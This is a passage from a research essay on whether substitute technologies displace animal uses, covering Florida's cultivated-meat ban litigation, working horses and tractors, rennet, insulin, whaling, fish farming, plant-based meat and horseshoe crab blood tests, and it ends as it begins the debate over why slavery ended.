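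The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected both arguments on 23 March 2026. Judge Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, wrote that Florida had banned a finished product without telling Upside how to make it. A law specifying how to harvest the cells or what to build the tank from would have been closer to what the Act forbids. On ingredients, Brasher noted that a recipe for fried chicken would list chicken, milk and flour, not "chicken cells".

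This means a state may ban an inspected plant's chicken altogether, even though it may not regulate how the plant makes it. Other appeals courts had already used similar reasoning to uphold state bans on horsemeat and on foie gras from force-fed birds. Florida was therefore using a power that states have also used to restrict the eating of animals, and a victory for Upside might have weakened those bans.

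The decision was narrow. The court upheld a refusal to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Florida from enforcing the ban while the case continued. It found that Upside was unlikely to win on preemption, but did not decide whether the ban was otherwise constitutional or whether cultivated chicken counts as poultry under the 1957 Act. The trial judge had meanwhile dismissed the preemption claims. Upside did not appeal that dismissal, so those claims are now over, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell Cultured Meat*.

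One claim remains, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or unduly burden that trade. WLJ, a livestock newspaper, reported that Judge Mark Walker allowed this claim to continue in April 2025, but noted that the ban might not benefit Florida's farmers.

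In May 2026 Upside asked the judge to strike down the ban as "economic protectionism" (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Lab-Grown Meat Ban Lacks Legal Basis, Producer Says*). That July, National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026) reported that state officials had called the claim vague and unsubstantiated. DeSantis's and Simpson's promises to protect Florida's farmers are now important evidence for Upside. But the ban applies equally to cultivated meat made in Florida, so Upside has to show that the law favours the state's conventional farmers over out-of-state competitors that grow meat from cells.

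A judge in Texas allowed a similar claim to proceed in January 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban on Cultivated* (2026). If either claim succeeds, it could threaten the other state bans.

### Do people want to eat it?

Surveys suggest that people are divided over whether they would try cultivated meat. In a survey published in 2022 by Britain's Food Standards Agency, 34% of respondents were willing to try it. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about half of American adults said they were unlikely to. These answers are weak evidence about sales, because few respondents had ever seen cultivated meat and someone who would try it once may not buy it every week. Opinions about unfamiliar proposals can also be very unstable, as the polls on banning slaughterhouses showed.

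There is little evidence from purchases because so little cultivated meat has been available to buy. Wildtype told Green Queen that its salmon had been on sale every week since the FDA cleared it in May 2025, but this shows only that the company could supply it. Upside's chicken launched on eight menus, at prices from $12, according to VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*. A million pounds a year would make four million quarter-pound portions, so eight restaurants would each have to sell almost 1,400 a day. To sell that much, Upside will need far more outlets and customers who keep buying once the novelty has worn off.

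Some leaders in the cultivated meat industry doubt that it has shown enough demand. Cecilia Chang of Mission Barns told Green Queen that the two biggest challenges were proving clear demand and making a profit at scale. Niya Gupta of Fork & Good, which makes cultivated pork and beef, said the industry had yet to show that many customers would pay for its products.

### Price or politics?

The timing suggests that bans did not cause the collapse in investment. By AgFunder's count, annual funding fell by 82% between 2021 and 2023, before Florida banned cultivated meat. California and most other states never banned it, yet companies sold very little there. The main problem was probably the product itself, though investors may also have feared future bans, and venture capital became scarcer generally after 2021.

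Finn thinks cultivated chicken makes no sense as a business unless its cost falls dramatically. Quality has also been a problem. Gabor Forgacs, a co-founder of Fork & Good, told AgFunderNews that blends of plant protein and cultivated cells sold as steak had only a fraction of the texture and flavour people expect.

Friedrich, GFI's founder, disagrees and blames scarce capital, slow approvals and bans rather than the science. He quotes Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, who has reviewed cost models from five companies and thinks the companies could match conventional meat on cost if they built commercial-scale factories. But investors may be refusing to fund those factories because they doubt the models, in which case scarce capital is partly a result of the price problem.

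Friedrich's point about approvals is stronger. Companies could not sell cultivated meat for human consumption in the European Union at any price, and a company waiting for permission still has to pay its staff. Wood, Consavage Stanley and Daly (2026) interviewed people in the American industry for *Trends, challenges, and opportunities for the United States alternative meat and seafood*, and those people named policy as a major challenge alongside taste, price, demand and scale. On the evidence so far, price and quality explain most of the failure in the United States, while regulation in Europe kept consumers from trying the product at all.

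Bans could matter more if cultivated meat becomes cheap. In WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026), supporters of the industry say the bans could suppress competition before the new products become established. Florida's legislators took little political risk by banning cultivated meat in 2024, because nobody was making it in the state and almost no voters had bought it. A cheap and popular product would be harder to ban but would also give ranchers much more reason to lobby.

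Substitutes for animal drug tests face less of this kind of opposition. A drug company buys animal tests, so it would benefit from a cheaper substitute, whereas a rancher sells animals and would lose business to one. If the people who profit from an animal use can get the substitute banned, the substitute needs enough political support to stay legal, as well as a better price, to make that use obsolete. Legislators in Indiana and Texas must decide in 2027 whether to let their bans lapse.

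## How were animals replaced in the past, and what became of them?

Cultivated meat has hardly begun to compete with farm animals, so evidence of what happens to animals when a substitute replaces them has to come from older cases. The largest is the working horse. American farmers replaced about 23 million horses and mules with tractors between the First World War and 1960, and the surviving records cover both the machines and the animals.

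### The working horse in the United States

Machines at first increased the demand for horses. In a talk to the Philadelphia Society for Promoting Agriculture, the historian Ann Greene points out that the number of horses and mules grew by 67% in the 1850s, while the railways grew from 9,000 to 30,000 miles. Trains replaced wagons on long routes, but passengers and freight still needed horses to reach the station. New farm machines such as the reaper needed horses too. By 1910 there was one horse for every three people.

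Cities gave up their horses first. Electric streetcars spread quickly from the late 1880s, although most cities kept some horse-drawn lines for another two decades, according to a book by the historian Ernest Freeberg quoted in *The Forgotten Impact of Horse Flu* (Splice Today, 2020). Greene notes that the number of urban horses increased even during this period, because growing cities had more goods to deliver. Their numbers fell steeply later, with the spread of cars and lorries. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of the tractor, cites estimates of 3.45 million non-farm horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

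Farms took much longer to replace their horses and mules, whose numbers peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and then fell for about 40 years. The table combines population figures from Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
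|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

### Tractor against team

A horse has to be fed every day, while a tractor uses fuel only when it works. Each farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year, and in 1915 the country's horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres. Farmers also had to look after the animals, and the government estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving about 760 million hours of this work a year. A tractor also helped farmers finish ploughing in time, which sometimes mattered more than the cost per acre.

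Early tractors could do only part of a horse's job. The huge machines of the 1900s could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing corn. Henry Ford's Fordson (1917) was the first mass-produced tractor, and in 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The Farmall (1924) was the first general-purpose tractor that could work between rows. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95% of new ones had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

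Economic historians who compared costs during the transition usually found little difference between a tractor and a team of horses, which is puzzling because tractors replaced horses so completely. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the costs stayed close because horses became cheaper as tractors improved. Farmers could not quickly reduce the number of horses already alive, so prices fell with demand. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed also became cheaper, partly because tractors increased the supply of crops. Farmers therefore had much less reason to raise new horses, even when it could still make sense to work the ones they had.

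Olmstead and Rhode measured this with a ratio that they jokingly call "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q in finance:

q = price of a mature horse ÷ cost of raising a colt to age three

If q is below 1, a farmer who wants a horse does better to buy one than to breed one. By one estimate, based on data for 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10% fall in q reduced the ratio of colts to all horses and mules by about 7% to 9%. If the same relationship held for larger changes, halving q would have reduced this ratio by roughly 38% to 47%.

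Breeders reacted quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to maintain the population. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Breeding horses for farm work was therefore becoming obsolete about 20 years before farmers stopped needing them.

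Many farmers kept horses or mules during the shift to tractors. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also had them. Some jobs still required animals, small farms had more trouble getting credit for a tractor, and many farmers were fond of their animals.

Farmers in the American South kept using horses and mules longest. Csorba (1959) explains in the government report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that labour there was relatively cheap and that many farmers grew too little cotton or tobacco to justify a tractor. Unwanted horses from elsewhere also kept horse prices down. Caterpillar dealers in California, for example, shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South. In 1956 about a third of American farms still worked a horse or mule on at least one day, but two-thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days.

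### What humane campaigners contributed

Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) in 1866 and persuaded New York's legislature to pass an anti-cruelty law that gave its agents police powers. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Horse Flu Epidemic That Brought 19th-Century America to a Stop*, Freeberg describes how Bergh stood at major junctions in New York when influenza spread through the country's horses in 1872, inspecting passing teams and ordering sick animals back to their stables. The law helped some horses, but it regulated their treatment and did not forbid their use. Freeberg credits trolleys and the internal combustion engine with resolving the moral problem of the horse-powered city.

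Campaigners welcomed the new machines, and humane societies' journals applauded each experiment with horseless transport. Greene gives reformers a larger role. Around 1900, many of them declared that "the horse must go". Greene argues that horses declined because people came to believe horses were holding America back.

However, the reformers acted mostly out of dislike for manure in the streets, unpredictable animals in traffic, and the monopolies that ran horse-drawn streetcars, rather than out of concern for the horses. Greene's explanation also fits cities better than farms, where breeding followed prices closely and the best-known lobby in the debate, the Horse Association of America, campaigned against the tractor.

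### What happened to the surplus horses

Farmers sent relatively few of their unwanted horses to slaughter before the late 1940s. From 1940 to 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million horses and mules, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million, according to Csorba's figures. The number slaughtered was equivalent to 6% of that year's decline in 1940 and 49% in 1956. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

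These percentages are only a rough guide. Csorba's figures for animals that "disappeared" from farms match the net fall in numbers, so they leave out deaths offset by births. They also leave out plants without federal inspection and start long after the cities had given up most of their horses.

Horses on the western ranges had worse prospects. Ranchers had let their herds breed in the open. McLaughlin's *Badlands Broomtails*, a history of wild horses in North Dakota, dates the end of the strong market for these horses to just after the First World War. In 1925 Montana banned abandoning horses on the open range and declared abandoned horses a public nuisance (Montana Code Annotated, *Abandoned horses on public range declared public nuisance subject to condemnation*, 2023). Officials had to auction the horses they rounded up, and the county would destroy or otherwise dispose of any that received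 no bids (Montana Code Annotated, *Sale of abandoned horses*, 2023).

Horses became a source of meat after losing an earlier use. One meatpacker in Portland, Oregon, slaughtered about 300,000 range horses between 1925 and 1930, according to TIME's *Wild Horse Round-Up*. The company shipped most of the meat to the Netherlands and Scandinavia, and sold the hides for baseballs and shoes. A University of Oxford web page quotes a 1933 veterinary article about the three Chappel brothers, who crossed heavy European stallions with light western mares to produce a horse specifically for meat.

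### Rennet, insulin and the turnspit dog

Three smaller cases differ from the horse's in what the animal supplied, but in none of them did a law end the use.

| Animal use | When the substitute took over | Part played by law | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working horses in the US | About 1890 to 1960 | Anti-cruelty laws came first but did not ban the work | Riding, racing, carriage rides and a little farming and logging |
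| Calf rennet for cheese | From 1990 | Regulators permitted the substitute | Some traditional cheeses, such as Parmigiano Reggiano |
| Pig and cattle insulin in the US | 1982 to 2006 | Regulators permitted the substitute | Pig insulin for diabetic dogs |
| Turnspit dogs in Britain | About 1750 to 1900 | None | Nothing |

Rennet is an extract from the stomachs of young calves that cheesemakers use to curdle milk. Its main active ingredient is the enzyme chymosin. By the 1960s cheese production was outgrowing the supply of calf stomachs, so some makers switched to enzymes from moulds, which were cheap but could make aged cheese bitter. Scientists then put the calf gene for chymosin into microbes. In 1990 the FDA approved the microbial chymosin, the first ingredient from a genetically engineered organism that it had allowed in food. It was cheaper and more consistent than calf rennet, and by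 the late 2000s it was in an estimated 80% to 90% of cheese made in the United States and Britain.

This probably saved very few calves. A dairy cow has to give birth to produce milk, and farmers still sell surplus calves for veal or beef. The stomach was a by-product, so replacing it removed only a small part of a calf's commercial value.

Insulin also came from by-products. Doctors in Toronto first treated a diabetic patient with an extract of cattle pancreas in 1922, and drug companies were soon buying pancreases from slaughterhouses. They needed about two tons of pig pancreas to make eight ounces of insulin. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria. It cost more than animal insulin at first, and trials found little difference in how well the two controlled blood sugar. Its clearest advantage was that its supply did not depend on how much meat people ate.

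American manufacturers stopped making cattle insulin for people in 1998 and pig insulin in 2006, although some patients preferred animal insulin. Pigs and cattle still went to slaughter for their meat.

The turnspit was a small, long-bodied dog that ran inside a wheel to turn meat over a kitchen fire. An English book on dogs described it in 1576. Mechanical spits driven by weights, springs or rising smoke already existed, but they replaced the dogs only as they became cheap enough for ordinary kitchens. A machine needed no food or training and did not run away. Turnspits were common in Britain in 1750, scarce by 1850 and gone by 1900, though nobody counted them. Parliament banned dog carts in London in 1839 and more widely in 1854, but it did not ban the use of dogs in kitchens. People had kept turnspits for their work and stopped breeding them when the work ended. A stuffed turnspit called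 Whiskey is in a museum in Abergavenny, Wales.

### Killed, no longer bred, or kept for pleasure

When people no longer need a kind of animal, they may kill or abandon the ones they have, as happened to many range horses. They may also let the existing animals grow old and breed few or no replacements. The turnspit disappeared this way, and it explains much of the fall in horse numbers. The 1931 estimate implies that about 650,000 fewer foals were born each year than farmers needed to maintain their herds.

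Third, people may keep the animals for affection or sport. American horse numbers recovered from their low in the 1950s as more people rode for pleasure. Kilby reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003. EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry* gives 7.2 million for 2017, still more than twice as many as in 1960.

These horses were popular but not securely protected. Tractors had ended the demand for horses' labour, but owners could still sell the animals for meat. In 2006 the last three American horse slaughterhouses killed more than 104,000 horses for human consumption, according to the ASPCA's *Horse Slaughter*. They closed in 2007, after courts upheld state bans in Texas and Illinois, but dealers could still export live horses. The ASPCA's *Myth v. Fact on Horse Slaughter* (2016) reports that the number of American horses going to slaughter had not fallen since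 the closures. By 2023, exports to slaughterhouses in Mexico and Canada had fallen to just over 20,000, according to the ASPCA's *America's Dark Secret* (2024). A bill introduced in 2025 would ban these exports and prevent horse slaughter for human consumption from resuming in the United States, according to the ASPCA's *Horses Are at the Heart of Our History*.

Wild horses gained legal protection in 1971, long after most of the herds had gone. Until the 1960s people could capture them for pet food or shoot them to save grass for cattle. Congress protected them as "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West", a reason based more on American history than on the horses' welfare. The government still removes horses when it judges that a range has too many, and since December 2004 it has been able to sell those that nobody adopts without restricting what the buyer does with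 them. In 2005 it spent $20.1 million, about half of the programme's budget, on keeping captured animals.

Carriage horses are harder to replace with technology than haulage horses were, because tourists pay for the horse as well as the journey. The ASPCA has supported replacing New York's carriage horses with electric cars, but some customers will think a car is a poor substitute. Ending the use of carriage horses therefore probably depends more on persuasion or law than ending the use of delivery horses did.

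### Has technology done more than persuasion?

Some animal advocates conclude from cases like these that technology offers more hope than activism. Slaughter-Free America's *Cultivated meat and ‘technological solutionism’* argues that new technology has weakened animal industries more often than activists have. Its examples, taken from the advocate Paul Shapiro, are horses and whales. Shapiro says that whale oil lost its market to kerosene. The article does not predict that cultivated meat will end animal farming by itself, and it invites critics to offer a better account of the history.

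The history of the farm horse supports Shapiro's argument well, since the tractor, not Bergh's law, led farmers to stop ploughing with horses. But Shapiro credits the steam engine with starting the move away from animal-powered transport, whereas Greene's figures show that horse numbers grew rapidly alongside the railways, so anyone assessing steam as a substitute for horses in 1860 would have had to judge it a failure.

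A larger problem is that a list of successes leaves out the substitutes that failed. Steam ploughs reached American farms before petrol tractors, yet horse numbers kept rising. Even among tractor makers, about two-thirds of the 186 American manufacturers in 1921 left the industry within three years. A list of five successes would look the same whether inventors had tried ten substitutes or a thousand, but the next substitute's chance of success would be very different.

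The list also leaves out successful persuasion. Britain banned bull-baiting and bear-baiting in 1835, although no technology had replaced the animals. A fair comparison would start with all the important uses of animals at some date, such as 1850, and follow every substitute and campaign aimed at them, including those that achieved nothing. Without such a count, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that technology has been very effective where people wanted an animal's power or a particular chemical from its body. It tells us much less about uses in which people want the animal itself.

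Counting only the uses that ended also leaves out the same technology's effects on other animals. Rouk, another animal advocate, objects that industrial methods and motor transport helped to create factory farming, which harms far more animals than the horse trade did. In Olmstead and Rhode's figures, for example, farm horses and mules grazed the equivalent of about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, and by 1960 tractors had freed most of it, chiefly for dairy cows and beef cattle.

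## Does a substitute always reduce the use it could replace?

Tractors replaced nearly all farm horses and microbial chymosin replaced most calf rennet, but a new product can also sell well while people go on buying as much of the old one. The displacement rate measures how much the old use falls for each unit of the substitute that people consume:

D = (O₀ − O₁) ÷ S

S is the amount of the substitute consumed, O₁ is the old use that continues alongside it, and O₀ is the old use there would have been without it. If people eat 100 tonnes of plant-based meat and therefore eat 20 tonnes less animal meat, the rate D is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. The other 80 tonnes replace foods such as beans or add to the total that people eat. A rate of 1 means full replacement, and a rate of 0 means the substitute leaves the old use unchanged. The rate is negative if the substitute increases the old use.

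Nobody can observe O₀. Suppose a town ate 1,000 tonnes of animal meat last year and would have eaten 1,050 this year without the substitute, but eats 1,030. The rate is still 0.2, even though the town eats 30 tonnes more than last year. Anyone who compared only the two years would think the substitute had done nothing.

### Why the rate can stay below 1

Part of the loss comes from prices. When some buyers switch to a substitute, the old product becomes cheaper and other people buy more of it. In the simplest economic model,

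final fall = initial fall × s ÷ (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which producers cut output when the price drops by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases. Suppose 40 of the 100 tonnes of plant-based meat replace animal meat at the old price. If s and d are both 1, half of that effect survives, which gives the 20 tonnes in the example. If producers barely respond to price, with s at 0.1, less than a tenth survives.

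The old industry may also find new customers for its product, or use the same inventions as its competitor to cut its costs. A substitute can even increase total demand by getting people used to a kind of product, as cheap farmed fish may do for seafood. General growth in population and income, by contrast, can hide displacement by raising O₀, but it does not by itself lower the rate.

### Whaling after kerosene

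Most whales were killed after kerosene took over much of the market for lamp oil in the 1860s, although American whaling declined. People often cite whaling as a case in which a substitute saved the animals, but Richard York's 2017 essay *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, summarised on the energy and environment website Resilience, disputes this. Crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales between 1712 and 1899, while industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales of all kinds in the 20th century.

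Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Modern Whaling*, attribute the industry's recovery to new ways of catching blue, fin and sei whales, which had been too fast and strong for men in rowing boats and usually sank when killed. In 1868 the Norwegian Svend Foyn successfully hunted them with a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon from the bow of a small steamship. A steam winch kept the dead whale from sinking. The ship needed a crew of no more than a dozen, so Norwegians could make money from inferior oil in a weak market.

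Hydrogenation, a process that turns liquid oil into solid fat, then opened a much larger market for whale oil in soap and margarine. From 1929 manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone. According to Resilience, whale oil made up 37% of British margarine between 1932 and 1936. Factory ships with a ramp at the stern let crews process whales far from land. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales in 1925 to 40,201 in 1931, and reached a record 46,039 in the 1937–38 season.

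York argues that fossil fuels did more to expand whaling than to replace it, and that catches fell only when too few whales were left. The order in which whalers hunted species supports the point about scarcity. After the Second World War, the International Whaling Commission set quotas in "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers hunted the blue whale until it was scarce, then moved on to the fin and then the sei. The commission fully protected the blue whale only in 1965, and its suspension of all commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

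Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, reply that substitutes worked both times. They point out that the sperm whale catch was already falling in the 1840s, as coal gas, lard oil and vegetable oils took over parts of the market, and that kerosene sped up the decline. In the 20th century, they argue, effective bans came after good synthetic lubricants. In 1971, a year before Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act, one industry chemist said that suitable, economical replacements for sperm oil were available.

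Their account is convincing for the 19th century but weaker for the 20th. The United States listed the sperm whale as endangered in 1970, which restricted imports of its oil, so lubricant makers in 1971 had a legal reason to want replacements. Another speaker at the same meeting thought few of these replacements matched all of sperm oil's qualities. Sperm oil is a kind of wax that manufacturers cannot hydrogenate, and it had a separate market from blue and fin whale oil. A better lubricant therefore does little to explain why catches of those species fell.

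York's paper also shows less about kerosene than its title suggests. Foyn's ships ran on coal, and whalers would probably have acquired steam engines and explosive harpoons even without petroleum. If lamps had still burned whale oil, whalers might then have killed even more whales. Kerosene could have had a high displacement rate in lighting without replacing any whale oil in margarine, because it is inedible. Saving the whales through substitution would have required a substitute for each profitable use of their bodies, and hydrogenation created a new use in margarine after the use in lighting had nearly ended.

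### What the energy statistics show

York (2012) had earlier estimated displacement rates at the national level in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, using data from up to 132 countries between 1960 and 2009. York tested whether a country's fossil fuel use per person fell when its use of other energy rose, after allowing for income, fixed national features such as geography, and anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as world energy prices. Two versions of the model also account for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population.

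| Fossil fuel use measured | Allowing for | Displacement rate | Units of other energy needed to displace one fossil unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Income | 0.089 | 11.2 |
| Electricity | Income and the other factors | 0.079 | 12.7 |
| All energy | Income | 0.128 | 7.8 |
| All energy | Income and the other factors | 0.219 | 4.6 |

Nuclear power displaced somewhat more fossil electricity than the average, at rates of 0.16 to 0.22. Wind, solar and similar sources showed no significant effect, but York cautions that they were still too small to judge. Sikirica's 2024 follow-up, *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, covered 146 countries up to 2021 and again found only partial displacement.

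These rates are probably too low. A country whose demand for electricity surges may build dams and coal plants at the same time. Income captures only part of that surge, so the model's estimate of displacement can be small even if every dam made a coal plant unnecessary.

Recent electricity figures show how much the estimated rate depends on O₀. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), generation from low-carbon sources grew by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025, demand grew by 849, and fossil generation fell by 38. Dividing 38 by 887 gives a rate of only 0.04. But if demand would have grown just as much without the new clean power, fossil plants would have had to supply the extra 849 terawatt-hours, and the rate is (849 + 38) ÷ 887, or exactly 1. The actual rate depends on how much of the extra demand arose only because the new power was available. York's broader warning still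 holds, because even at a rate of 1, fossil use doesn't fall if total demand grows as fast as the substitute. Over the past decade, wind and solar grew fivefold while coal, oil and gas grew by 6%, 9% and 21%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

### Farmed fish and wild fish

Fish farming is a closer comparison for meat, because a farmed salmon can be nearly identical to a wild one. In *Aquaculture and the Displacement of Fisheries Captures*, Longo, Clark and colleagues (2019), including York, tested whether fish farming reduces the wild catch. They used data from 1970 to 2014 for every country where it was available, and allowed for factors such as income, population, urbanisation and fish exports. Fish farming significantly reduced the wild catch in only one of their nine models. They concluded that it mostly supplements wild fishing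 rather than replacing it.

TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, notes that the paper leaves unclear whether the wild catch would have been even higher without fish farms. There is also an economic reason to expect a low rate. *Fish Is Food*, a paper on the FAO's fish price index, points out that the world's wild catch cannot grow much because the sea has only so many fish. Extra demand therefore raises the price more than the catch. Farmed fish hold that price down, clearly for salmon but less so for tuna, which has few farmed substitutes. But crews may still catch everything the stock or the quota allows until fishing no longer pays, in which case s in the formula is close to zero.

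If that is right, the effect should appear only once farms are very large. Fletcher's *Can aquaculture really take the pressure off capture fisheries?* reports on a study of the 28 countries where farms produced more than fisheries by 2017. The study found only marginal displacement, and overfishing was probably still occurring in 18 of the countries. The share of fish stocks overfished worldwide has reached 37.6%, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026).

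Some fish farms also depend on the wild fishing they might replace. Current Conservation's *Does fish farming help conserve wild fish?* notes that farmed fish are often fed meal and oil made from wild fish. One large farmed fish may eat many small wild ones, so more fish could die in total even if it replaced a wild fish in someone's meal. Fish farming is also itself a use of animals. If it fully replaced wild fishing, wild stocks would benefit, but people would eat as many fish as before.

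### Does plant-based meat replace animal meat?

In *Impact of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives on Cattle Inventories and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), Lusk and colleagues modeled the American beef industry to estimate how cheaper or more popular plant-based meat would affect the number of cattle. According to The Cattle Site's *Research explores impact of plant-based meat alternatives on cattle* (2022), a 10% cut in the price of plant-based meat, or a 10% rise in demand for it, would reduce cattle production by about 0.15%.

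The 0.15% figure is low partly because plant-based meat had a very small market. If that market was 1.5% of the size of the beef market, a 10% rise in plant-based meat sales would equal 0.15% of beef sales, and the displacement rate would be about 1. If it was 5%, the rate would be about 0.3. Small changes in sales of such a small product will not do much for cattle, but the figure does not show what would happen if plant-based meat became a large industry.

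Lusk attributes the result partly to a low cross-price elasticity, which measures how much purchases of one product change when the price of another does. Most earlier estimates came from surveys. Lusk also describes a newer analysis of actual grocery purchases by Zhao and colleagues, which surprisingly found that plant-based and animal meat are complements. If so, meat sales would rise when plant-based burgers got cheaper, and the displacement rate would be negative. It seems unlikely that plant-based burgers make people want more beef. Both may sell better in barbecue season, or to families with one vegetarian, and such patterns are difficult to remove from sales data.

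In *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat*, a 2026 review in *Appetite*, Peacock concludes that plant-based meat would not currently replace most animal meat even if it matched animal meat on price, taste and convenience. Advocates often hope that matching it would be enough. The evidence includes hypothetical choice experiments, in which people choose between products at stated prices without having to buy them, and a 2022 field experiment by Malan and colleagues. Field experiments can be more informative because researchers can count the meat that people take as well as the substitute, but the count may not show whether a student who skips beef in the dining hall at lunch eats it elsewhere at dinner.

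A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum responded to an earlier version by objecting that few people working on alternative proteins strongly believe the market would switch automatically. Matching meat on price and taste could still be necessary for a large change, even if it is not sufficient. Peacock's conclusion also doesn't imply a low displacement rate. If shoppers bought plant-based products for a fifth of their meals and each one replaced meat, the displacement rate would be 1, even though most meat would remain.

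A substitute for beef may also increase the use of other farm animals. *Ethical and economic implications of the adoption of novel plant-based beef substitutes* modelled a shift that shrank America's cattle and beef processing sectors by 7% to 45%, and found that the resources released could help other animal industries, such as pork and poultry, expand. It takes well over a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one cow, so a small increase in chicken farming could raise the total number of animals killed even if far fewer cattle were killed.

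### From rabbits to horseshoe crabs

A substitute can shift the burden from one species to another, as happened with the test for fever-causing contamination in medicines. For decades, technicians injected samples into rabbits and took their temperatures. The usual cause of fever was endotoxin, a substance from the outer wall of certain bacteria. In 1956 the American scientist Frederik Bang reported that such bacteria made horseshoe crab blood clot. Bang and Jack Levin later turned an extract of the crabs' blood cells into a test, and from 1977 the FDA let companies use it in place of rabbits.

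The crab-blood test was faster, cheaper and more sensitive than the rabbit test, and it replaced rabbits for most products. It also let factories check their water and ingredients at many stages, which would have been impractical with rabbits. Companies on the American east coast now collect around a million crabs a year for bleeding, and fishery managers generally assume that about 15% die, or some 150,000 crabs. Whether this is better than testing on rabbits depends partly on whether crabs can suffer and how badly. Some rabbits also remained in use, because the crab test detects only endotoxin and other substances can cause fever too. A test on human blood cells can now detect many of those substances.

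In the 1990s Jeak Ling Ding and Bow Ho, in Singapore, copied the crab gene for factor C, the protein that endotoxin activates first. Cultured cells can use the gene to make the protein, called recombinant factor C, without more crab blood. A company began selling a test based on it in 2003, but for years manufacturers had to do extra work to justify using the test because the official rulebooks treated crab blood as the standard. The European Pharmacopoeia has included recombinant factor C as a separate test since January 2021. The United States Pharmacopeia added a chapter on recombinant reagents, which took effect in May 2025. Both still allow crab blood, so a company with an approved test that works doesn't have to switch.

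### When replacement is nearly complete

A substitute comes closest to fully replacing an animal use when it does everything that kept that use profitable. Cheesemakers wanted only one enzyme from a calf's stomach, and laboratories need only one protein from a horseshoe crab, which recombinant factor C supplies. Whale oil had too many uses for kerosene alone to replace it.

It also matters whether producers have to keep investing in the animals. Horse breeders cut back when prices fell. Whalers and fishing crews paid nothing to produce the animals they caught, so they could continue at prices that would have ruined a breeder. Livestock farmers, like horse breeders, have to pay to produce their animals, which is a reason to expect a good meat substitute to displace more livestock farming than fish farming has displaced wild fishing.

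Laws can eliminate much of the use that a substitute could replace but doesn't. Every buyer who switches makes the old product slightly cheaper for the rest, and a ban prevents the lower price from drawing buyers back. York similarly expects direct limits on fossil fuels, such as a carbon tax, to work much better than simply adding other energy sources.

Plant-based meat meets few of these conditions so far. Many buyers can taste the difference, and farmers who lose customers at home may be able to export. Cultivated chicken that was cheaper than conventional chicken and tasted the same would be much more likely to reduce the number of chickens slaughtered, provided that legislators let people buy it.

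## Did slavery and child labour end through moral change or obsolescence?

People have also exploited other people's labour, and the end of that exploitation is unusually well documented. Aristotle expected masters to need slaves until shuttles could weave by themselves. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free about 800,000 people in the colonies, long before any machine could harvest sugar cane. But slavery can become unprofitable even without a machine to replace it, and one famous book argued that this had happened in Britain's sugar colonies.

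### Williams's argument

The historian Eric Williams, who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, published *Capitalism and Slavery* in 1944. He had studied at Oxford under historians who celebrated the abolitionists as altruists, and he wanted to show that economic interests mattered more. His argument has four steps.

1. Slavery helped to finance British industry. According to *Slavery and British Industrialisation*, plantations returned an average of 13.5% a year on capital during the Seven Years' War (1756–63), when government bonds paid 3% to 3.5%. Williams did not claim that slavery caused the Industrial Revolution, only that its profits were one of the main sources of capital.
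2. The sugar colonies declined after 1783, and possibly from 1763. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) explains the reasoning. The first planters had the best soil, and British trade laws guaranteed them high sugar prices and privileged access to North American supplies. Williams thought these advantages could not last, especially after American independence.
3. Britain's new manufacturers wanted export markets, and had little use for laws that made sugar expensive to protect the planters.
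4. The manufacturers therefore turned against the planters. In Williams's words, "the capitalists had first encouraged West Indian slavery and then helped to destroy it".

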